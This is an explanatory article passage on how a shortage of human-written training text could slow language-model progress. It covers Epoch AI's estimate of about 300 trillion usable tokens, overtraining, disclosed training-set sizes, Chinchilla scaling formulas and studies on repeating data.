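# How a ceiling on training data would affect AI progress, risk estimates and economic growth forecasts

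## What a ceiling on training data means

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn mainly from text that people wrote for other people, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, looked at about 80 models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training datasets grew roughly 2.4-fold a year. They estimate that the text on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, grows by at most about 10% a year. If both trends held, training datasets would eventually outgrow the indexed web. Developers would then hit a data ceiling, the point beyond which additional useful text costs far more than before or does not exist.

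Nobody knows how much a ceiling on training data would matter. In 2023, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI systems. Villalobos and colleagues cite this figure as a reason to study the question. The answer depends on what runs short and on how models gain abilities from text.

### Tokens, pretraining and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole common words and sometimes fragments of rare ones. An English token averages about 0.8 words, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 125,000 tokens. Villalobos and colleagues measure data in tokens because "word" has no good definition in computer code or in languages written without spaces. They also distinguish the size of a dataset from the number of tokens a model processes in training. If a developer trains a model for two epochs, or full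 passes, on a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, the model processes 20 trillion tokens.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model gets a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next would have been given a little more probability. It does this for trillions of tokens. No human has to label anything, which is why plain text in bulk is so valuable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the many other techniques in modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that this one process produces.

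Loss is the score for those guesses, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model is given the first three words and assigns "chocolate" a probability of 20%, its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.2, or about 1.61. A better model that assigned 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and a model that was certain would have a loss of zero. If the first model also gave "really" a probability of 5% and "like" 50%, its losses on those tokens would be 3.00 and 0.69. Its loss on the sentence would be the average over all three tokens, 1.77. Researchers compute this average over a large body of text that the model has not seen. Because of the logarithm, doubling the probability of the right token always lowers its loss by 0.69, whether from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

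Many writers call this loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 5.8, roughly as if the model were choosing among six equally likely tokens each time.

Comparing loss between companies is hard. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, give different scores. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves more to guess at each step, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) avoids this by measuring loss per byte of text. The choice of test text matters too. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) notes that OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase. No outsider can repeat that test. But the choice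 of text may matter less than one would fear. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested publicly downloadable models on web text, code and a third mixture, and the three sets of scores correlated strongly.

### Compute, model size and data

Pretraining has three inputs. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model that training sets. Data is the text the model learns from. The research group Epoch AI maintains the catalogue behind Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which covers more than 3,700 models and records all three inputs where it can.

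Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, according to a rule of thumb that Magic uses. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The best-known answer to how to balance the two comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who found in 2022 that loss is lowest at around 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI uses that ratio to define compute-optimal training for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

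Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A dense, compute-optimal model trained with exactly 10^26 operations would have about 900 billion parameters and be trained on about 18 trillion tokens, far fewer than the roughly 300 trillion in Epoch AI's estimate of the usable public stock.

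However, developers often train smaller models on more text than is optimal, because smaller models are cheaper to run once millions of people are using them. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on about ten times as much text as it would have at the 20-to-1 ratio. At Llama's ratio, training with the same 10^26 operations would take about 58 trillion tokens. So when text runs short depends partly on how much developers want to save on running their models.

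### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, a second stage called post-training turns a predictor of text into something useful. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: further training on examples of good answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, or RL, the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. The task might be solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass a set of tests.

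RL needs tasks, a reliable way to score them, and compute to generate the attempts. The model writes most of the text itself, so a shortage of web pages does not limit this stage directly, although a shortage of good tasks could.

Post-training still depends on pretraining. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Pretraining loss does not measure this improvement in access. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that pretraining loss is independent of the RL stage, where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

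### Four ways to run out

People use "running out of data" for at least four situations, and each would act on AI progress in its own way.

In the simplest kind of ceiling, developers have already collected all public text, and the only new supply is what people go on writing. Datasets would grow by a few per cent a year instead of 2.4-fold. Such a ceiling would be visible years ahead, and all the largest developers would reach it at about the same time because they draw on the same web. They could still get some benefit from training on the same text again, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that repetition can stretch a dataset up to fivefold in practice.

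The remaining text may be poor well before that point. Quality has no accepted measure, so Villalobos and colleagues use a working definition they call fairly vague, in which one dataset is better than another if training on it gives a better model at a similar size. On that basis, they judge that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting the result. This kind of ceiling is gradual, because each further trillion tokens helps less than the one before, and better filtering raises it.

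In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how far filtering and collection can move the ceiling. They took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while newer model designs cut it by a factor of only 3.7. The runs were tiny, at most 10^19 operations, and Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less from careful selection because they have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They did not test text written by models. If such text helps little, they expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall, because a fixed collection can only be curated so well.

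Developers may also be unable to use some of the good text that exists. Epoch AI doubts that they will use private messages at scale, for example, because of the law and because the messages are split among rival companies. Parts of the open web are closing as well. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away, and EU law lets rightholders opt their work out of text and data mining by such machine-readable means.

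Few sites opt out of AI training, but those that do disproportionately hold the text that developers want, so counting sites understates the loss. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in five countries and found that between 0.7% (Germany) and 3.8% (the Czech Republic) opt out. An earlier audit by Longpre and colleagues, which Lawenda cites, found restrictions on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to three training collections, against 3.4% of a random sample. Another study he cites found that 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file block at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites.

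This third ceiling can also fall quickly. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger protocol, reports that between April 2023 and April 2024 crawler restrictions grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5% of the tokens in the collections studied, and over a quarter of tokens from the best-maintained domains. A single company's default settings can restrict many sites at once. In Lawenda's national lists, defaults chosen by platforms and hosting firms account for 15% to 78% of opt-outs. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of sites using Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, block AI training. A licence fee or a change in the law can restore access to restricted text, so this kind of shortage would raise costs and favour developers with money or with text of their own. Some of the restricted text may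 end up in training sets anyway, because compliance with robots.txt is voluntary.

The fourth possibility is that some knowledge was never written down, such as how an electrician finds a fault by feel, when a negotiator chooses to stop talking, or which attempts a mathematician abandoned before publishing a proof. More text of the usual kind would not help, because it would leave out the same things. Loss could keep falling anyway, since researchers measure it on text with the same gaps. Models would be strong at work that people document and weak elsewhere. RL might fill the gap where a computer can check the result, but for other work somebody would first have to record people doing it.

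### From data to risk and growth

A shortage of text can affect risk estimates and growth forecasts only through its effect on model capability. With less new data, loss falls more slowly, so models are less capable than they would have been if the trend had continued. Less capable models can do less damage and less useful work, which changes estimates of catastrophic risk and forecasts of economic growth. Other factors can offset or delay the effect at every step.

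Without new human-written text, developers can still lower a model's loss by making the model larger, training on the same text again, filtering the text better or generating more text with models. They can also train more efficiently. Magic reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the compute.

The link between loss and capability is looser. Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it is much less useful for predicting what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). RL then adds capability that loss does not reflect at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of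 two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many capability tests into one score.

Ivanov used 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how fast index scores rose with loss held constant. They rose 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models were improving. He wanted to judge Pachocki's proposal that AI companies agree on limits for loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. A data ceiling that froze loss would impose the same limit without an agreement, so progress would continue at roughly half speed. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading closed models, especially if their developers had no other way left to improve. Those developers would surely try to keep improving their models.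 According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic objects to a limit on pretraining because companies would get more out of RL and use the waiting time to find better training methods. A shortage of text would give them the same two incentives.

Slower AI progress would leave more time to test and monitor models, which ought to lower the risk in any given year. But if a data shortage pushed companies towards reinforcement learning (RL), the shortage might reduce risk by less than it reduced capability, because RL brings its own difficulties for alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. The main delay in the economic effects is adoption. Firms can take years to reorganise around a new tool, so a slowdown in model progress might not show up in economic output until long after it began.

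A ceiling on training data matters to forecasters because short timelines to very capable AI and high forecasts of economic growth both extend a trend that has depended on growing inputs. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 came five years after GPT-2, which was barely coherent, and used ten thousand times as much compute, and that chip supply has been the only major limit so far. If text becomes a second limit, forecasts that extrapolate from compute alone will overestimate the speed of progress.

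## How much usable text exists and when it would run out

How soon text becomes a second limit depends on how much usable text there is and how fast training sets are growing. The standard estimates of both come from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In June 2024 they estimated the effective stock of public human-written text, adjusted for quality and useful repetition, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training sets to match that stock between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028.

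There seems to be no newer estimate of the whole stock of text. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, August 2026) still relied on Epoch AI for the warning that good public text could run out within six years.

### Counting the text

Villalobos and colleagues start by estimating the number of pages in Google's index. They picked 100 words, ranging from common to rare, measured how often each one appears in a large sample of clean web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely from word to word, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

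An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Combining these central estimates with the one for the number of pages gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published median, from a simulation that draws each quantity from its whole range, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to build most open training sets, is smaller, at about 130 trillion tokens. An estimate for the whole web, including the parts that search engines cannot reach, is larger, at 3,100 trillion, and is based on the number of internet users and how much they write.

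Most of this text is of little use for training. The judgement that developers can use 10% to 40% of it is based on a few experiments. In one, Marion and colleagues filtered Common Crawl down to a fifth of its size with the usual methods, then discarded half of what remained. A model trained on the remaining 10% did best, and adding back the discarded text seemed to help no more than repeating that 10%.

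The last adjustment is for repetition. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text several times can help as much as having 3 to 15 times more text. Reaching 15 would take a very wasteful number of passes, so Villalobos and colleagues capped the multiplier at five.

Keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion different tokens, and counting each of them three times gives the figure of 300 trillion. This matters when comparing that figure with real training sets, because some developers report unique tokens and others report every token the model processed.

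### Projecting demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected the size of future training sets in two ways. The first extends the past trend of 2.4-fold growth a year from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, training sets would pass a quadrillion tokens by the end of the decade.

The second projection starts from compute. If D is the number of tokens and C the number of operations, the rule of thumb for training compute and the 20-to-1 ratio of tokens to parameters give C = 6 × (D/20) × D, which rearranges to

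D = √(20C/6).

A training run of 5 × 10^28 operations would need about 410 trillion tokens, which is close to the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues expect by 2028, after a few more years of web growth. Data needs grow with the square root of compute, so a run with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. The projection based on compute follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then falls below it, because electricity, chip production and money limit the size of training runs. The final forecast gives equal weight to this projection and an extrapolation of the historical trend.

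Errors in the estimated stock of text have a fairly small effect on the date when it would be fully used. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, halving the stock brings that date forward by less than ten months, and the tenfold gap between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens changes it by only about 2.6 years. The forecast is much more sensitive to whether demand keeps growing at that rate.

### Overtraining

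The 2028 date assumes that developers train compute-optimally. Many instead overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text to reduce running costs. At a given compute budget, raising the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Demand grows by roughly that factor in a year, so full use moves from 2028 to 2027. Raising the ratio a hundredfold takes ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025.

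The most profitable amount of overtraining depends on customer demand. Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer that splits a fixed compute budget between training a model and running it, where demand rises with the model's quality and falls with its price. Under some assumptions about demand, the most profitable policy was almost compute-optimal, while others favoured overtraining by a factor of five or about a hundred. They considered a factor of five reasonable for the largest models, since heavy overtraining is expensive at that size and mostly happens with small models.

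According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models whose parameters anyone can download grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and recent ones had about 20 times the compute-optimal ratio. Many new models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of the network for each token, so their ratio is much higher when only active parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That is about 21 tokens per parameter in total but 670 per active parameter.

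Training compute depends on the active parameters, so such designs need a lot of text for the compute they use. By the usual rule of thumb, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 operations to train. A dense compute-optimal model trained with the same compute would have needed only about 6 trillion tokens. If a developer scaled up DeepSeek's design at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a run of about 8 × 10^26 operations would use all 300 trillion tokens. That is far below the 5 × 10^28 operations in the central forecast.

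### The forecast that failed

The first version of this forecast, from 2022, was that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024, according to Villalobos and colleagues. PBS's 2024 news report *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* gives the forecast date as 2026. Villalobos and colleagues had assumed that high-quality text was about half filtered web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, and estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens.

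Training sets passed 10 trillion tokens roughly when that forecast predicted, but developers didn't run out of text. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists Llama 3-70B at 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and Qwen2.5-72B at 18 trillion that September.

Two findings raised the estimate of how much usable text exists. Penedo and colleagues built a 5-trillion-token dataset entirely from Common Crawl and showed that models trained on carefully filtered web text can outperform those trained on curated collections. Because the web is far larger than any library of books and papers, this raised the estimate about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues then showed that models can train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

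The estimate grew at least tenfold in two years because researchers learned to use text that already existed, which is a reason to suspect that 300 trillion tokens is also too low. But the same two corrections can't be made again, because the new estimate already covers the whole indexed web and allows for repetition. Even if developers could use 40% of web text instead of 20%, the stock would only double, which would delay the date it runs out by about ten months.

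### The largest disclosed training sets

The *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of open-weight models last updated in February 2026, lists how much data developers reported using. The table below combines its largest entries from 2025 and 2026 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and with Beam, which the AI company Reflection describes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Released | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of 300 trillion |
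|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 | 13% |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 | 10% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 | 10% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | Nvidia | December 2025 | 25 | 8% |
| Beam | Reflection | November 2026 | 23.8 | 8% |

The largest disclosed training set is about 40 trillion tokens, which is 40% of the low estimate of 100 trillion and far below the central estimate. Text was projected to run out in 2025 if models were overtrained a hundredfold, but that year has passed and no one has reported a training set as large as the central estimate.

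Some of these totals also overstate how much human text the developers used. About half of Kimi K2.5's tokens come from a second round of training on a mixture of images and text. Some totals also include text written by models. The tracker lists more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, which was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens, which would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers tested. About 70% of that corpus came from Nvidia's Nemotron data, so adding up different developers' totals would count much of the same text twice.

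The largest disclosed training sets have fallen behind the earlier trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, which implies about 58 trillion tokens in 2026, up from 10 trillion in 2024. The largest is still the 40-trillion-token set Meta reported in April 2025, and the largest from 2026 is smaller. If growth resumed now at the old rate, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens, the whole stock, in early 2029. If they stayed at their current size, no single run would ever use the whole stock.

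It's hard to know whether the leading closed models follow the same pattern, because their developers rarely say how much data they use. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. At that level, a model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio would use more than 100 trillion tokens, or a third of the stock, compared with 18 trillion for a dense compute-optimal model.

Reflection's account of Beam shows how much web text a company can discard when it builds a training set. Reflection started with 245 billion raw pages and had 97 billion after removing exact duplicates. At Epoch AI's average page length, those 97 billion pages would hold about 170 trillion tokens. The final collection had 13.7 trillion unique tokens, some of them from code and PDF files, so Reflection kept less than about 8% of its deduplicated web text. That is below the 10% to 40% range, but the comparison is rough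 because Reflection also removed near-duplicates and may have discarded usable text. If 8% is the right share for the whole indexed web, the effective stock is probably between 100 trillion and 200 trillion tokens.

Better filters could recover some of the text that standard filters discard. Reflection tested a standard set of web filters on the technical pages it had kept and found that the filters would have discarded 80% to 88% of the tokens, about 1.8 trillion in all.

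*Beam Model Technical Report* also shows which kinds of text are scarce. On average, Reflection trained Beam on its computer code 2.3 times, its science and mathematics 2.1 times and its English web text 1.5 times, but did not use all the text it had in other languages. Reflection repeated data partly to make the run longer and partly to give the model more training on valuable material, so the repetition is only partial evidence of a shortage. Still, Reflection started with hundreds of billions of web pages and chose to repeat code and science rather than lower its standards to get more new text.

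### Text that developers cannot get

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens counts text that a search engine can find, whether or not its owner lets AI companies use it. Even if crawler restrictions removed a quarter of the stock, AI companies would run out only four months earlier. The restrictions probably harm the quality of the available text more than its quantity, since the best-maintained sites restrict access the most.

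Developers can pay for some of this text. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A trillion tokens is about eight million books of 100,000 words, which would cost $24 billion at that price. Ordinary licences should be much cheaper than a settlement over piracy, but the total shows why companies buy books for their quality and cannot rely on them for large volumes of text.

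The judge in that case had also ruled that Anthropic could legally train on printed books it had bought and scanned. According to *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026), AI firms now buy between 1,000 and a million printed books at a time, and the book-database company ISBNdb promotes books printed before 2022 because they contain no AI-generated text. A million books would add only about 0.125 trillion tokens, less than 1% of Beam's unique text.

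Far more text sits on private platforms. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook alone has accumulated about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments. Adding social media and instant messages to a generous estimate of the indexed web would give a raw total of about 3,000 trillion tokens, but would delay full use by only a year and a half. Much of this private text is also poor training material. Only the platforms' owners could easily use it, which would give Meta an advantage its rivals couldn't buy.

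Hiring people to write new text would be slow and expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Scarcity by language

Text in a particular language can be scarce even with a global stock of 300 trillion tokens. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese, according to figures Stan cites from the internet tracker W3Techs. WeChat and Douyin, two of China's largest platforms, do not share their data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their work.

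The shortage is probably smaller than the 1.3% figure suggests. At 1.3%, the indexed web would hold under 7 trillion tokens of raw Chinese text, and perhaps 1.3 trillion after filtering. But according to Epoch AI, SkyPile, a dataset used to train a Chinese model released in 2023, held 6 trillion tokens, roughly half of them Chinese. Estimates of each language's share of the web also vary widely. English accounts for about 45% of pages in Common Crawl, but one observatory of online languages puts its share of web content at 20%.

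Four of the five largest training sets in the table belong to Chinese developers, so the shortage of Chinese text has not kept their training sets small. A developer can fill most of a training set with English and still get a model that works in another language. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose pretraining data was 73% English in the first stage and 90% in the last. But English text cannot supply detailed knowledge of local law, medicine or business, so a shortage of Chinese text is more likely to leave gaps in those subjects than to hold back a model's general ability.

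China's government is trying to fill such gaps. In June 2026, its National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robotics. Much of the knowledge in those industries has never been on the public web in any language, so the plan could add data that Epoch AI's estimate leaves out.

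## What happens when compute grows and data does not

A developer that has run out of new text can still buy more chips. The extra compute can lower loss, but the gains shrink as spending grows.

### The Chinchilla formula

Most estimates of those gains start from a formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper in which Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at about 20 tokens per parameter. They trained models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on varying amounts of text, and fitted a curve to the final losses:

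L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the measurements. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

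The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The formula gets its popular name from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their results. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for that model, so limited data added about twice as much loss as limited model size.

Making a model larger shrinks only the term A/N^α. If D is fixed, a larger model brings the loss closer to E + B/D^β but never below it.

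### A worked example with 300 trillion tokens

Suppose a developer has 300 trillion tokens, Epoch AI's central estimate of the usable public stock, and can get no more. Raising 300 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 11,300, so B/D^β is 410.7/11,300, or 0.036. The floor is therefore 1.69 + 0.036 = 1.726.

To see how much room is left above that floor, one needs the loss of the compute-optimal model for the same text. For a given compute budget, loss is lowest when a 1% increase in model size would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in data, which means that

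α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size term is then 0.28/0.34 of the data term, or 0.030, and the loss is 1.756. Making a compute-optimal model larger can therefore lower its loss by at most 0.030, which is equivalent to raising the probability of each correct token by about 3%.

A gain of 0.030 is small, but at this point it would take a lot of compute even with unlimited text. Along the compute-optimal path, the part of the loss above E is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.154. Cutting that part from 0.066 to 0.036 takes about 50 times as much compute. So, by this formula, making models larger on fixed data could improve the loss by at most as much as a 50-fold scale-up with unlimited text. The factor of 50 is the same for any amount of text, because D cancels out. Epoch AI ran a similar calculation and puts the gain at about two orders of magnitude.

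No developer would get the whole gain, since reaching the floor takes an infinitely large model. The table below gives the losses for more realistic increases in compute, calculated from the published constants. The last column gives the increase in compute that would reach the same loss if new text were available.

| Compute relative to the optimal run on 300 trillion tokens | Loss with enough new text | Loss with text fixed | Equivalent increase with new text |
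|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.756 | 1.756 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.736 | 1.740 | 6 |
| 100 | 1.723 | 1.733 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 1.713 | 1.729 | 31 |
| Unlimited | 1.690 | 1.726 | 50 |

Pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, according to figures used in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years. With fixed text, it would bring about as much improvement as 2.1 years of compute growth did when text was not fixed. The next tenfold increase would take another 1.7 years and bring only as much as about five months of that earlier growth. In this simple model, a data ceiling slows progress in pretraining gently for the first few years and much more sharply after that.

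### How the answer changes with the constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants do not fit the original measurements well. They did not have the raw data, so they recovered about 240 losses from the colours of the dots in a published chart, and their own fit was much closer. One of the original paper's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up.

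The new constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With 300 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal loss is now 1.839 and the floor is 1.828, so the remaining gain shrinks from 0.030 to 0.011. The smaller gain is still equivalent to about 56 times as much compute, compared with 50 times under the old constants. This is because a compute-optimal model would be so close to E that even a gain of 0.011 would take a large increase in compute.

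The two sets of constants differ much more in the optimal model size they imply. With the original constants, the optimal model for 300 trillion tokens has 1.4 trillion parameters, or about 210 tokens per parameter. With the new ones, it has about 22 trillion parameters, or 14 tokens per parameter. If a developer instead starts from the usual 20 tokens per parameter and would have kept that ratio, the remaining gain is equivalent to only about 8 times more compute with the original constants and about 80 times more with the new ones.

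The higher figure is more believable. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best ratio in three ways, and Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the original constants conflict with the other two methods and the new constants agree with them. It is therefore reasonable to say that the formula implies a gain worth between 50 and 100 times more compute. The level of the floor is much less certain, because the standard error on E is 0.03, nearly three times the entire gain of 0.011.

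### Going over the same text again

The formula treats every token as new. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested how much repeated tokens help in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models with between 10 million and 8.7 billion parameters, some for up to 1,500 epochs. In one set of experiments, they held model size and total training tokens constant and varied the number of unique tokens. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion tokens. The models' scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly.

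Half a per cent is small compared with the gains developers were making in 2023. But for a model with a loss of 1.756, it would be about 0.009, or nearly a third of the gain that remained in the worked example.

After about four epochs the value of repetition drops. Muennighoff and colleagues describe this by replacing D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data, D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

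U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of passes after the first. R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value, and it was about 15 in the experiments. At that value, four passes over a text (R = 3) are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text. For 16 passes the multiple is 10.5, and it can't exceed 16 however many passes are made.

The stock of 300 trillion tokens is about 100 trillion different tokens counted three times each. If a developer repeated those 100 trillion tokens without limit, D′ would approach 1,600 trillion and the floor in the worked example would drop from 1.726 to 1.713.

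That is too optimistic, because repetition can do harm. With enough passes a model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. In the formula for D′, another pass can be useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula badly underestimates the loss of models trained for 44 epochs.

### Scaling laws that include overfitting

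Several groups published formulas in 2026 that allow for overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. Their simplest formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U.

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, but each extra pass adds a penalty, which is larger when the model has more parameters per unique token. The constant P measures how badly a given training method overfits.

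A fuller version of the formula has four constants in the penalty instead of one, so each extra pass can do more harm than the last. Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded that a developer short of text should increase the number of epochs slightly faster than model size. Using this version, Lovelace and colleagues found instead that, beyond a certain budget, it is better to train a larger model for fewer epochs. They tested this by training the model each formula recommended for the same text and compute. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the older formula's model had 950 million parameters and reached a perplexity of 19.3 after seven epochs. The fuller formula's model had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 17.7 after three.

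Other studies also disagreed about whether larger models tolerate more repetition or less. According to Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, the answer depends on what the experimenter holds constant. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters at up to 300 tokens per parameter, and compared each repeated run both with a single pass over the same text and with an equally long run on new text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of text, was close to

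0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R × N)/U.

Repetition does more harm when there are more extra epochs and when the model has more parameters per unique token. As models grow, the best number of epochs barely changes if unique text grows in step, but falls quickly if the amount of unique text is fixed. With one billion unique tokens, the best number fell from about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for a model with 2 billion.

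Under a data ceiling, text is fixed while models keep growing, so the useful number of epochs should fall over time. But the largest models start with plenty of unique text for their size. A compute-optimal commercial model has about 20 unique tokens per parameter, while the 2-billion-parameter model had only half a token. For a model of 5 trillion parameters that makes four passes over 100 trillion unique tokens, z is 0.15 and the formula gives an extra loss of about 0.003 bits per byte. At four bytes per token, that is about 0.007 in the units of the worked example, close to the half a per cent that Muennighoff and colleagues measured on a far smaller model. Results from two quite different sets of experiments therefore agree that about four passes add little loss when unique text is plentiful relative to the model.

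The order of repetition also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of cycling through the whole text, loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. They also found that more predictable kinds of text lost value faster with repetition.

### Training methods that get more from each token

How badly a model overfits also depends on how the developer trains it. Kim and colleagues asked how low loss could go on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Most of their experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text, with models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With standard settings, loss fell at first as they added epochs or parameters, then rose. The lowest loss they reached with these settings was 3.75.

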